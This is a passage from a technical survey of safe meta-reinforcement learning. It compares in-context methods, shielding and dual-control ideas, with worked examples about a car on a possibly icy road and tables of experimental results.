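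In the three navigation problems, goals and obstacles tend to be near the centre during training and near the edge during testing. The probability of placing an obstacle in a cell is proportional to $e^{-\alpha r}$ in training and $e^{\alpha r}$ in testing, where $r$ is the distance from the centre and $\alpha = 0.5$. A corner of the nine-by-nine grid is therefore about 17 times less likely than the centre to get an obstacle in training, and about 17 times more likely in testing. Moeini and colleagues prove that the two distributions stop overlapping as $\alpha$ grows without limit. At 0.5 they overlap, so the test layouts can occur in training, but rarely. The test speeds are new values within the training range.

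SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in all five environments, and it did better than every baseline. Two of these baselines, MAML with a cost penalty and Xu and Zhu's SafeMeta, adapt by updating their weights in the new task. MAML never became both safe and effective. SafeMeta earned high returns in the speed problems but didn't reduce its violations. SCARED worked better with a longer context. Its standard context of 1,500 steps is just long enough to hold all 50 episodes of SafeDarkRoom.

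Moeini and colleagues also tested the budget input with 100 values in each environment, from 1 to 10 in SafeDarkRoom, 10 to 50 for Point and Car, and 0 to 5 for the running robots. Returns rose with the budget, and the highest episode cost in each run stayed close to the budget. This is the best evidence for relying on training alone, because that maximum covers every episode, including the first. But the published curves average the maximum over tasks, so a few tasks could have gone well over budget.

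### Copying a learner, then copying a better teacher

Unlike SCARED, which learns by trial and error in the training tasks, algorithm distillation learns from records of another algorithm's progress. It runs an existing learning algorithm on many tasks, records the episodes from the first poor ones to the last good ones, and trains a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because the transformer learns to imitate improvement, it should also improve in a new task. The safe version, Safe AD, adds costs to the records and gives the transformer two targets, the return still to be earned and the cost budget still left. The user sets both at test time.

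In the tests by Moeini and colleagues, Safe AD copied PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained algorithm. It adapted in SafeDarkRoom, but more slowly than SCARED. It also needed about 4 million environment steps and 25 million parameters, compared with 1 million steps and 6 million parameters for SCARED. With Ant, Safe AD's cost rose over the episodes while its return fell.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, attribute part of the problem to the training records, which show a constrained learner's policy improving but not how to search for a hidden task at low constraint cost. In HalfCheetah, the older Safe AD never incurred any constraint cost but did nothing useful, with a negative return in every episode.

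They therefore replace the learner with a teacher hand-designed for each environment. The teacher first searches for the task, then switches to an expert policy that uses what the search found. In DarkRoom, their larger version of the grid, the searching teacher tries a new move with probability $0.1 + 0.9\,B/B_{\max}$, where $B$ is the remaining budget and $B_{\max}$ is its maximum. Otherwise it waits, and it never repeats a move that incurred a cost. In the running problems, it raises its speed every 25 steps, as long as the budget covers another attempt, until it learns the speed limit by incurring its first cost. The student thus copies a teacher that identifies the task by slightly exceeding the limit while the budget allows it.

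Even this teacher went over budget in 5% to 13% of recorded episodes with the stronger expert, and in 5% to 33% with a deliberately weaker one. The main models learned from both.

The range of starting budgets in the records also matters. When every record started from the maximum budget, the DarkRoom data covered 179 of 400 combinations of return target and remaining budget. With randomly drawn budgets, it covered all 400, and Safe AD's return rose by 0.167 while its violation rate fell by 8.5 percentage points. Among the other environments, only HalfCheetah showed improvements in both return and cost with random budgets for both of the methods that Kwon and colleagues tested.

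The second of these methods, A-Lag, is a halfway step between training and checking. It adds a small network that predicts the immediate cost $\hat c$ of each action, and it adjusts the frozen policy between episodes:

$$\pi_\lambda(a|H) \propto \pi(a|H)\,e^{-\lambda \hat c(H,a)}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{G_c(\tau_k) - d}{B_{\max}},$$

keeping $\lambda$ between 0 and a maximum. This is the usual Lagrangian update, but it runs during deployment and uses the costs that the agent has actually incurred. In DarkRoom, $\eta = 1$ and $B_{\max} = 15$. If the budget is 3 and the first episode costs 9, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.4. An action whose predicted cost is one standard deviation higher than another's then becomes about a third less likely relative to it.

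The table compares Safe AD with A-Lag, both trained on the new teacher's records. The return is the average over the last three episodes, and the other columns cover all episodes. Excess is the average amount by which episodes go over budget, counting episodes within budget as zero.

| Environment | Return: Safe AD / A-Lag | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.894 / 0.832 | 3.85 / 3.45 | 22.9% / 18.0% | 0.60 / 0.39 |
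| Point | 0.173 / 0.164 | 10.04 / 9.69 | 13.9% / 13.7% | 4.20 / 3.88 |
| Car | 0.489 / 0.461 | 14.77 / 11.80 | 20.7% / 16.4% | 5.84 / 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 / 218.5 | 3.70 / 3.59 | 12.3% / 15.8% | 2.46 / 1.99 |
| Ant | 350.9 / 286.4 | 5.55 / 4.08 | 35.6% / 18.4% | 2.17 / 2.23 |

Mean cost is a poor guide to whether an agent keeps to its budget. Budgets for Ant ranged evenly from 0 to 15, averaging 7.5. Safe AD's mean cost was only 5.55, yet it went over budget in more than a third of episodes. An episode over budget doesn't by itself break a limit on expected cost, but a user who sets a budget of 2 would probably want to know how often the agent incurs a cost of 10. Kwon and colleagues therefore report how often and by how much each method exceeded its budget, as well as its mean cost.

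A-Lag's correction also has a smaller effect than it appears to have in the table. With $\lambda$ held at zero, the same Ant network went over budget in 21.0% of episodes, so most of the improvement over Safe AD came from differences between training runs. Turning the correction on reduced violation rates by between 0.2 and 3.7 percentage points across the five environments. In Ant, it raised the excess in the remaining violations from 1.56 to 2.23. One likely reason for the small effect is that the correction covers only one step ahead, so it can't penalise a harmless action that leads to an unsafe one.

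### Checking each action against the remaining budget

A shield can look further ahead by checking whether the budget covers all the cost an action is likely to lead to. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to SCARED. The paper argues that SCARED's policy is given the remaining budget but can still assign a high probability to an action whose future cost exceeds it.

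An encoder turns the history and the current state into a latent vector $z_t$. During training, a second network has to predict the next latent vector, the reward and the cost from it, which encourages the encoder to keep whatever affects future cost. Four cost critics then estimate the total cost to come after each action. At run time, the shield takes the highest of the four estimates and subtracts it from the remaining budget $B_t$:

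$$b(a) = B_t - \max_{i} Q_{c,i}(z_t,a).$$

For a robot with continuous actions, the shield draws eight candidates from the policy. A candidate whose margin $b$ is zero or positive gets a weight of 1, and any other gets $e^{b}$. The shield then picks one with probability proportional to its weight. For example, if the remaining budget is 3 and three candidates have predicted costs of 2, 3 and 5, their weights are 1, 1 and 0.14, and the agent takes the third about 6% of the time. A hard version excludes candidates with a negative margin, and if none remain, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

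These critics use the whole history, whereas the critic in ISDAC's filter uses a single draw from the belief. But taking the highest of four estimates doesn't make the shield pessimistic about the task, because all four critics learn from the same training tasks. With an empty history, each should converge to the average cost over those tasks. For the car on the possibly icy road, that average is 0.2 skids for a fast step followed by caution, so the highest estimate should also be about 0.2. If the budget is 0.1 skids and the critics' estimates are in skids, the fast step gets a weight of $e^{-0.1} = 0.90$. The brake test, with a predicted cost of 0.05, gets a weight of 1. The shield barely discourages the fast step because its penalty depends on the absolute amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the budget.

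The theory behind the shield describes how its errors accumulate. For one step, Kwon and colleagues prove that

$$b_{t+1} \ge b(a_t) - \Delta_t - L\varepsilon,$$

where $b_{t+1}$ is the best margin available at the next step. $\Delta_t$ is the amount by which the critic's estimate falls short of the cost just incurred plus the critic's own estimate of what comes next. $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in predicting the next latent vector, and $L$ measures how sharply the critic's estimates change with that vector. Over an episode that starts with a non-negative margin, the overspend is at most the sum of these errors at every step, plus the extra predicted cost of each action the agent chose over the cheapest candidate.

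None of these terms is guaranteed to be small. When Kwon and colleagues measured a discounted version of $\Delta_t$, the critic's estimate was too low on 10% to 30% of steps, depending on the environment. In addition, their theorem covers the unscaled margin, but in their experiments they multiplied the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before comparing it with the predicted cost. This may offset some of the critics' pessimism, but it leaves predicted overspending of up to 25% or 50% of the remaining budget unpenalized. They state that their analysis "does not certify closed-loop safety".

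The shielded agent did better in experiments than the guarantee requires. After the first few episodes, it had a higher return than SCARED in four of the five environments and an equal or lower average cost in all five. The table gives the change relative to SCARED, averaged over a range of budgets and all episodes.

| Environment | Return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | +54.4% | −44.1% |
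| Point | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| Car | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| HalfCheetah | −39.1% | −81.3% |
| Ant | +31.0% | −74.2% |

The average cost exceeded the budget mainly when the budget was close to zero. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to small errors in the model or critic, but the weak penalty for small violations could produce the same pattern.

The shield's improvement in returns is surprising because it only makes some of the policy's own choices less likely. In SafeDarkRoom with a budget near 1, the agent with the shield reached the goal in more than 40 of 50 episodes, while SCARED reached it in fewer than 10. But the two agents also differed in training. The shielded agent's encoder learned from the extra prediction problems, and in SafeDarkRoom the shield was already active while the agent collected its training data. Some of the gain probably comes from training, so the result is weaker evidence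 for run-time checking than it appears from the table.

HalfCheetah had the largest latent prediction error of the five, and the shield reduced its return by more than a third to avoid costs that were already low. Switching to the hard version raised both the return and the cost. A strict threshold isn't necessarily safer if the estimate it depends on is wrong, because a small error can move an action across the threshold.

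### Predicting the next state, with a margin for error

A shield can also check physical predictions instead of a learned estimate of future cost. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots when mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity change between episodes. The agent isn't told these values.

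It infers their effects with a function encoder, which writes the unknown dynamics as a weighted sum of fixed neural networks:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,f_i(s_t,a_t).$$

Training fixes the functions $f_i$ before deployment, using data from many different dynamics. In a new task, the agent only has to find the weights $w_i$ that best fit the transitions it has observed. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, fast enough to solve repeatedly while the robot moves. The policy receives the weights together with the state and uses them as a description of the task. But the weights are a single best estimate, so they don't show how uncertain the agent is.

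Conformal prediction supplies the missing uncertainty. From the sizes of recent prediction errors, the shield calculates a radius $\Gamma_t$ that should contain the next error with probability $1-\delta$. An adaptive version of the method widens or narrows the radius as new errors arrive. Let $\nu$ be a known safety function that is positive when a state is safe, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a minimum clearance, and suppose it changes by at most $L_\nu$ per unit of distance. An action passes if

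$$\nu(\hat s_{t+1}) - 2L_\nu\Gamma_t > 0.$$

The factor of 2 allows for errors in predicting both the robot and its surroundings. If the predicted clearance is 0.5, $L_\nu$ is 1 and the radius is 0.1, the score is 0.3 and the action passes. The shield samples several actions from the policy and chooses at random among the best-scoring ones that pass. If none passes, it takes the highest-scoring one. To save time, it skips this procedure when the robot is far from any hazard.

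The guarantee concerns the long-run fraction of steps with a violation. If the radius really does contain the error with probability at least $1-\delta$ at each step, then

$$\lim_{H\to\infty}\frac1H\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c_t\Big] \le \delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1 and reflects how often the agent has no action that passes. With $\delta = 0.02$, the value used in the experiments, and an action that always passes, the bound is 2%, or 20 violations in every 1,000 steps. If no action passes 5% of the time, it rises to 6.9%. If no action ever passes, it is 100% and says nothing. Looking only one or two steps ahead makes this more of a problem, since a robot on a slippery floor may have to start braking long before the shield sees a hazard.

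Kwon and colleagues tested the method on eight problems from Safe-Gym, in which a Point or Car robot has to reach a goal, press a button, push an object or drive in a circle. During training, the physical parameters varied between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests used values outside this range, from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. The policy's training also included a term that discouraged actions close to ones with high expected cost. The six baselines, all standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms, received the true parameters as inputs.

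Even so, the shielded agent had the best combination of return and violation rate, both during training and on the new dynamics. The training term and the shield each helped on their own and worked better together. The full check ran on 7% to 29% of steps and made episodes take 5% to 45% longer to run. The problem is easier than SafeDarkRoom in one important respect, because the shield is given a definition of danger and information about the surroundings, so the agent has to infer only how it will move.

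### The first episode

With an empty history, the agent has no evidence about which task it is in. If two tasks start in the same state, even a perfectly trained network must choose its first action from the same distribution in both, and context collected later can't prevent a mistake in that action.

In the A-Lag experiments, the multiplier was zero throughout the first episode because the agent hadn't yet incurred any costs. Kwon and colleagues found that both the violation rate and the excess cost fell after the first episode in every environment. The mean cost dropped sharply at that point in HalfCheetah and Ant. The teacher had learned the speed limit in these two environments by exceeding it, so the student had seen high-cost first episodes in training. On training tasks, the multiplier peaked within the first three episodes in four environments. In DarkRoom it peaked around the tenth,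 so the agent kept becoming more cautious for longer.

The Q-Barrier shield acts from the first step, yet the Point and Car robots initially incurred higher costs with it than with SCARED. Kwon and colleagues report that the shield's cost first fell below SCARED's in the third episode for Point and the second for Car. From then on, it averaged 2.99 against SCARED's 4.0 for Point (25.3% lower) and 2.37 against 2.95 for Car (19.7% lower). Over all 15 episodes, the reductions were only 2.1% and 1.0%, so the higher early costs must have cancelled nearly all of the later gains. If the two sets of averages describe the same runs, the shield's cost was about 6 higher than SCARED's in each of the first two episodes for Point, and about 8 higher in the first episode for Car. Budgets ranged from 10 to 50, so this extra cost could use up most of a small budget. Returns were also higher in the early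 episodes, which suggests that the agent was exploring more boldly.

The constraint that Kwon and colleagues set for the shielded agent limits the average cost over all episodes in a task, whereas SCARED's limits the cost of every episode. With 15 episodes and a budget of 10, an agent could incur a cost of 150 in the first episode and none afterwards and still meet the average limit. The shield checks the budget afresh in each episode, so it wouldn't allow this much cost if its critics predicted it, but they have the least information at the beginning. The per-episode constraint is better for a robot that must avoid even one bad episode, and SCARED's results for the highest-cost episode are encouraging. But in SafeDarkRoom and the two navigation problems, an agent can be sure of not hitting an unseen obstacle in the first episode only by standing still.

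The guarantee for adaptive shielding gives no protection at the start, because it covers a long-run average, which no finite number of early violations can change. The shield's safety margin may also be too narrow when the car first drives fast. If the car has driven slowly for several steps, its predictions have been accurate whether the road is dry or icy, so the conformal radius has shrunk, even though slow driving gives no evidence of what will happen at high speed. If the fitted weights still describe a dry road, the shield predicts no skid, adds a small margin and lets the car accelerate.

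## How much learning caution costs

A car that drives slowly because the road may be icy gives up some reward at every step. It may also miss the evidence that would let it speed up, and this second loss can be much larger because the car then stays slow for the whole drive. Control theorists studied this conflict between caution and learning decades before meta-RL existed.

### Steering and probing at once

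The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum coined the term "dual control" in 1960 and 1961. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) treats it as the same idea as Bayesian reinforcement learning. A controller of an uncertain process has to both steer the process towards the objective and disturb it to learn how it responds. An ordinary adaptive controller learns only from past observations, while a dual controller also takes account of what it will observe later. The Bayes-optimal agent in a BAMDP does the same, and the optimal dual controller is just as hard to compute.

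Uncertainty is a reason both to act gently and to experiment. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, separate these effects by splitting the expected future loss into three parts. The deterministic part is what the loss would be if the controller's estimates were exact. The caution part comes from uncertainty that the present action can't reduce but can amplify, since a large action with an unknown effect makes the outcome more variable. The probing part comes from the uncertainty that will remain at later decisions, which a larger action reduces. Their controller chooses the action that minimizes the sum of the three.

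In their example, the state starts at zero and follows

$$x_{k+1} = 0.7\,x_k + b\,u_k + 3.5 + \text{noise}.$$

The controller applies two pushes, $u_0$ and $u_1$, and its loss grows with the state's distance from zero. In one of the seven cases, its estimate of $b$ has mean 0 and variance 0.5, so it can't predict whether a push will raise or lower the state. Four of the five practical controllers that Bar-Shalom and Tse compared set the first push to zero, because on average a push does no good and adds scatter. This provides no information about $b$, so their second push is also zero, and their average loss is 24.10. The optimal controller starts with a push of 1.67 in an arbitrary direction, then uses the second push to correct the state based on how it moved. Its average loss is 17.60. Bar-Shalom and Tse's own controller, which approximates the value of probing, pushes harder than the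 optimal one and has an average loss of 18.70.

In the other six cases, the controller has some information about the direction, so even a cautious controller, which allows for its uncertainty but never plans to learn, still acts and learns by accident. Its loss was within 0.5% of the optimum in five of these cases and within 5% in the sixth. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this to accidental learning and the short horizon. Ignoring the value of information increased the loss substantially only when caution led the controller to do nothing.

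### The caution trap

Ritschel (2026), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture at the Technical University of Denmark, gives the formula behind this failure. In its simplest form, a controller wants the output $b u$ to reach a target $w$, and its estimate of $b$ has mean $\hat b$ and variance $p$. The push that minimises the expected squared error for the next step alone is

$$u = \frac{\hat b^2}{\hat b^2 + p}\cdot\frac{w}{\hat b}.$$

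If $\hat b = 1$, a variance of 1 halves the push and a variance of 4 cuts it to a fifth. A smaller push produces a weaker response, so the controller learns less about $b$. If $b$ also drifts over time, its variance grows and the next push is smaller still. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. When $b$ is constant, the variance doesn't grow, but a controller that has stopped pushing can't reduce it either, as with the car on the original icy road.

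The standard remedies add probing to a cautious controller. *Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002) describes this approach as the starting point of many practical designs. The designer can set a minimum size for the push, limit the estimate's uncertainty, penalize uncertainty in the loss, or add a test signal to the control. Each of these sacrifices some accuracy now for better accuracy later. These remedies are harder to apply when the informative action does damage. For the car, a minimum push would be a minimum speed, which on ice could cause the skid the designer wanted to prevent.

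Probing isn't always worthwhile. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) studies a controller with a single state variable that has to do well against an adversary. The best policy never explores, because the adversary can amplify the effect of a probe one step before the controller can use what the probe revealed. A designer who judges the car purely by its worst case would also avoid probing, because on ice a brake test can only add skids. The argument for probing depends on giving some weight to tasks in which the probe reveals favorable conditions.

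### What safe behaviour reveals

An agent escapes the trap without taking risks only if its safe actions lead to different observations in different tasks. For a safe action $a$, the average evidence per step in the true task $z$ against another task $z'$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D(a) = \sum_o P_z(o|a)\,\ln\frac{P_z(o|a)}{P_{z'}(o|a)},$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes. If $D(a)$ is zero for every safe action, the agent can't tell the tasks apart, however long it waits. If it is positive, the waiting time is roughly the required change in the log odds divided by $D(a)$.

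Suppose the car's wheels slip a little, harmlessly, on 30% of slow steps on ice and on 10% of slow steps on a dry road. A slip multiplies the odds of ice by 3, and a step without a slip multiplies them by 7/9. On a dry road, the average evidence against ice is

$$0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.116$$

per step, in nats, the unit of evidence on a natural-log scale. Lowering the belief in ice from 0.2 to 0.01 takes $\ln(99/4) \approx 3.21$ nats, or about 28 slow steps on average, and the drive lasts only ten. Even ten steps without a slip would bring the belief down only to 0.02. With the humming tyres from the earlier example, the evidence is 0.37 nats per step and the same change takes about nine steps.

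A looser standard lets the car act sooner on the evidence from slips. Suppose the car has no brake test and may drive fast once it assigns ice a probability of 0.1 or less. Four slow steps without a slip are then enough, and on a dry road the first four slow steps are slip-free about two times in three. The car's expected reward rises from 10 to 13.3. But slip-free runs also occur on ice, so the car skids on 31% of icy roads.

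The length of the task matters as much as the quality of the evidence. If the surface stayed the same for 100 steps, a car on a dry road could drive slowly for 28 of them and still earn 172 of a possible 200. The reward lost by waiting is roughly fixed, so it becomes a smaller share of the total the longer the agent stays in one task.

Ni and Kamgarpour note that earlier work on meta-RL without constraints needs fewer samples when it assumes that the tasks are well separated or "strongly identifiable". For an agent that must explore safely, such assumptions help only if it can tell the tasks apart using safe actions.

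Another way to learn safely is to infer the danger of an untried action from a similar one. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) assume that safety changes gradually from place to place. If a rover measures a spot as 2 units above the safety threshold, and safety can fall by at most 0.5 units per metre, then everything within 4 metres is safe. The rover may enter a new spot only if it can classify the spot as safe and can get there and back safely. It repeatedly visits the most uncertain spot that might enlarge the known safe region. Up to measurement accuracy, this process would eventually cover the largest region that any algorithm could classify as safe without visiting unsafe places. A car with a continuous throttle could learn in a similar way by speeding up a little at a time and watching for slip,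 but a car with only two speeds has no intermediate action to try.

### Being able to return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to get home. Most exploration algorithms assume that an agent can reach any state from any other, so that it can eventually undo every mistake. A crashed helicopter can't undo its mistake. They therefore allow an exploration policy $\pi_o$ only if some return policy $\pi_r$ would bring the agent back to its home state with a high enough probability after a recall at a random time $T$:

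$$\sum_M b(M)\,\Pr\nolimits_M\big(\text{reach home} \,\big|\, \pi_o \text{ until } T,\ \text{then } \pi_r\big) \ge \delta.$$

$\delta$ is the safety level, so a higher value means more caution. The probability is averaged over the agent's belief about the task, so at $\delta = 0.98$ the agent is allowed to strand itself with certainty in tasks that together have a probability of 2%.

The same return policy must work in every task. If the way home is through one of two exits and the robot doesn't know which, every task has a route home, but no single policy finds it in all of them. Average dynamics are misleading here, as they were in the betting game. Under them, a door that is permanently locked in half of all buildings would seem certain to open if the robot kept trying.

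Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a standard logic problem into a maze. Each passage is open only if a particular hidden statement is true, and the belief covers every combination of true and false statements. A way home exists in at least one version of the maze exactly when the logic problem has a solution.

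Their algorithm uses a stricter requirement that it can check. It plans with the average dynamics but subtracts a penalty from the estimated chance of returning whenever the outcome of a move differs between tasks. For a move that is possible in a fraction $q$ of tasks and impossible in the rest, the penalty is $2q(1-q)$ per attempt. Suppose the only way back is open with probability 0.8. Under the average dynamics, the robot needs 1.25 attempts on average, each with a penalty of 0.32, so the estimated chance of returning is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, while the true chance is 0.8. The method never overstates safety, but here its estimate of the risk is twice the true value, so it rules out some exploration that would meet the original requirement.

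Within this limit, the agent maximises its reward plus an exploration bonus. In the first experiment, the agent moves over a grid whose squares have heights from 1 to 5. It can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. The bonus is proportional to the number of unseen squares that a move would reveal. With the safety constraint, the agent explored a larger share of randomly generated grids than standard explorers did, because the standard explorers dropped into places they couldn't climb out of.

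The second experiment simulated a rover on a real 2 km by 1 km stretch of Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The experiment measured success by how much the entropy, or total uncertainty, of the rover's height map fell.

| Safety level $\delta$ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
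| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

Lowering the tolerated chance of being stranded from 30% to 2% reduced the information the rover gathered by almost four-fifths. But the rover with no constraint gathered the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A constraint based on the average dynamics did just as badly, even at 0.98. The results cover one area, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere. They do show that some caution can increase learning when a mistake ends the exploration. Unlike the car on the icy road, the rover could measure the ground from a distance before driving on it.

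### Exploring for information under a pessimistic limit

An exploration bonus can also work with learned models. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, describe an algorithm that first explores without regard to reward. In each episode, it chooses the policy expected to pass through the states and actions where its model is most uncertain, subject to a pessimistic limit on cost:

$$\max_\pi\,\max_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_t \|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f'} J_c(\pi,f') \le d.$$

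Here $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty, and $f$ and $f'$ range over the dynamics that the data still allows. New data lowers the worst plausible cost, so more policies satisfy the limit. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising reward under the same limit. SPiDR adds a penalty wherever its simulators disagree, whereas ActSafe seeks out such disagreement as long as the worst plausible cost stays within the limit.

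An agent that pursues only reward may never reach the best policy, As and colleagues argue, because that policy can lie outside the initial safe set and the agent has no reason to explore near the boundary. They also argue that safety filters keep the agent safe but can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration.

Under smoothness assumptions, ActSafe provably meets the limit in every episode with high probability, and eventually finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it can reach safely. The required number of episodes grows at least in proportion to $T^6/\varepsilon^2$, where $T$ is the length of an episode, so doubling the length multiplies this part of the bound by 64. The best policy here is chosen only from those the algorithm can reach by expanding its initial safe set, so the theorem doesn't contradict the caution trap. The set might not grow if nothing in it is informative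 about the danger.

On two simple control problems, ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration, while a version without pessimism and an unconstrained explorer both did. ActSafe also ended with a lower reward than either, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism. On Safety-Gym problems with camera images, it had far fewer violations than LAMBDA and earned slightly less reward. The exploration bonus mattered most when rewards were rare. On three such problems, ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued only reward, and it exceeded the cost limit only once.

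The camera experiments began with 200,000 steps of data collection, less than 5% of the total, in which violations didn't count. As and colleagues compare this to a supervised trial period. An agent in meta-testing has no such period in the new task, although meta-training could provide a similar one beforehand. Wendl and colleagues also object that ActSafe can collect very little reward while it explores. Its reward guarantee covers only the final policy, whereas their theorem for SOOPER limits the total reward lost over all episodes.

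Very few meta-RL methods from 2025 and 2026 reward an agent for gaining information about the task under a cost limit. Neither Li and colleagues' agent nor Ni and Kamgarpour's has an information bonus, so each learns about the task only from what it observes while pursuing its other objectives. The closest thing to deliberate search is the hand-designed teacher that Kwon and colleagues' models learned to copy.

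### Budget, probability or delay

What an agent gives up to gain information differs between the competing views. The table compares these views on the ten-step drive, which now includes both the brake test and the harmless wheel slips. The pessimistic car checks each action against a limit of 0.1 skids over the worst 20% of its belief and may not randomise.

| Requirement | What the car gives up for information | Expected reward | Skids on ice |
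|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 skids on average | A share of the cost budget | 16.87 | 0.5 |
| 90% chance of no skid, checked before each action | A 5% chance of a violation | 16.2 | 0.25 |
| At most 0.1 skids over the worst 20% | Five slow steps, then the test | 11.4 | 0.04 |
| No skids ever | Nothing, and it may never speed up | 10 | 0 |

Under the averaged limit, the car can use the budget for the most informative action straight away, so it loses little of the reward of 18 it could earn if it knew the surface. However, this puts the people on the icy roads at risk. Lee and colleagues' planner lost about 5% of its reward in the chain problem when it had a second unknown to learn.

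A tolerated probability of violation has nearly the same effect here, except that it never runs out as a budget does.

The pessimistic car may use the brake test only when its belief in ice is at most 0.08. Its belief falls that low after five slow steps without a slip, which happens on 59% of dry roads, and the car then has four steps left to drive fast. On the other dry roads, it drives slowly to the end. Ni and Kamgarpour's agent is also delayed, but over many episodes. Their lower bound shows that caution while learning doesn't cause all of that delay.

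Of these losses, only the delay can become small. If the same surface lasted for 100 steps, the pessimistic car on a dry road would drive slowly for about ten steps, do the test and then drive fast, earning about 188 of a possible 200. On ice, misleading observations would cause it to test at most 35% of the time, because the chance that the observations ever favour a false hypothesis by a factor of $k$ is at most $1/k$, and here $k$ is 2.875. A quarter of those tests cause a skid, so the car would average fewer than 0.09 skids on an icy road.

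## What happens when the belief is wrong

The results for the pessimistic car assume that its initial belief is correct and one road in five is icy. Suppose instead that the car trained mostly in mild weather and starts with a 0.02 probability of ice, while the true rate is still 0.2. An averaged limit of 0.1 skids per drive then allows it $0.1/0.02 = 5$ skids on each icy road, and it uses them all because driving fast earns more even on ice. The true average is $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ skid per drive, ten times the limit.

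If $\hat p$ is the agent's prior, $p$ is the true distribution of tasks and costs are never negative, the true average cost satisfies

$$\sum_z p(z)\,J_c^z(\pi) = \sum_z \frac{p(z)}{\hat p(z)}\,\hat p(z)\,J_c^z(\pi) \;\le\; d\,\max_z \frac{p(z)}{\hat p(z)}.$$

How far the true average can exceed the limit depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not their difference. If the car believed that half of all roads were icy and the true share was 68%, the error would again be 0.18, but the true average could exceed the limit by at most 36%.

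The belief can also become wrong later if the encoder infers the wrong task from the evidence, the evidence comes from behaviour unlike that in training, or the task changes.

### A wrong prior

The views differ in how much they rely on the prior. The table shows the average number of skids on an icy road when the car plans with the right prior and the wrong one.

| Requirement | Belief in ice 0.2 (right) | Belief in ice 0.02 (wrong) |
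|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 skids on average | 0.5 | 5 |
| 90% chance of no skid, checked before each action | 0.25 | 1 |
| At most 0.1 skids over the worst 20% | 0.1 | 1 |
| At most 0.1 skids in each task | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A wrong belief does the most harm under the averaged limit. The car that checks each action also drives fast at first, because its belief gives a 98% chance of no skid. Its first skid corrects that belief, and the car slows down.

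A pessimistic limit protects against some errors in the prior. A CVaR limit at level $\alpha$ bounds the average under every reweighting of the prior that raises no task's probability by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$, so the true average stays within the limit if the prior understates no task's probability by more than that. For this car, a level of 10% would be enough, but it would still allow 0.5 skids on ice, the same number the averaged limit allows with the right prior.

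The per-task limit uses only the list of possible tasks, not their probabilities. If the designer left ice off the list, this limit would fail too. Bayes' rule couldn't correct the omission, because a task with a prior probability of zero also has a posterior probability of zero, whatever the agent observes.

When the prior is merely too low, a long task gives the agent time to correct it. The car's error is equivalent to about 2.5 nats of false evidence against ice. With the harmless wheel slips from the earlier example, each step of slow driving on ice provides 0.154 nats of evidence for ice. Undoing the error therefore takes about 16 slow steps, but the drive lasts only ten.

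Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study such short tasks. They measure the error in the prior by its total variation distance $\varepsilon$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. For the car, $\varepsilon = 0.18$. In a task of $H$ steps where the average rewards of different actions differ by at most $B$, an agent with the wrong prior loses at most

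$$2\,n\,H^2\,\varepsilon\,B$$

in expected reward, compared with the same algorithm using the right prior. The number $n$ measures how sharply the agent's choice of action responds to its belief. Posterior sampling has $n = 1$, and an agent that bases each choice on $k$ draws from the belief has $n = k$.

The proof shows that the wrong prior changes each action with probability at most $2n\varepsilon$. Over $H$ steps, the two agents' histories therefore differ with probability at most $2nH\varepsilon$. A different history can reduce the total reward by at most $BH$, so the expected loss is at most $2n\varepsilon BH^2$. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about a quarter of this bound, so the $H^2$ factor is unavoidable in the worst case. For a ten-step task with $n = 1$, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.05, so it is uninformative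 for the car example.

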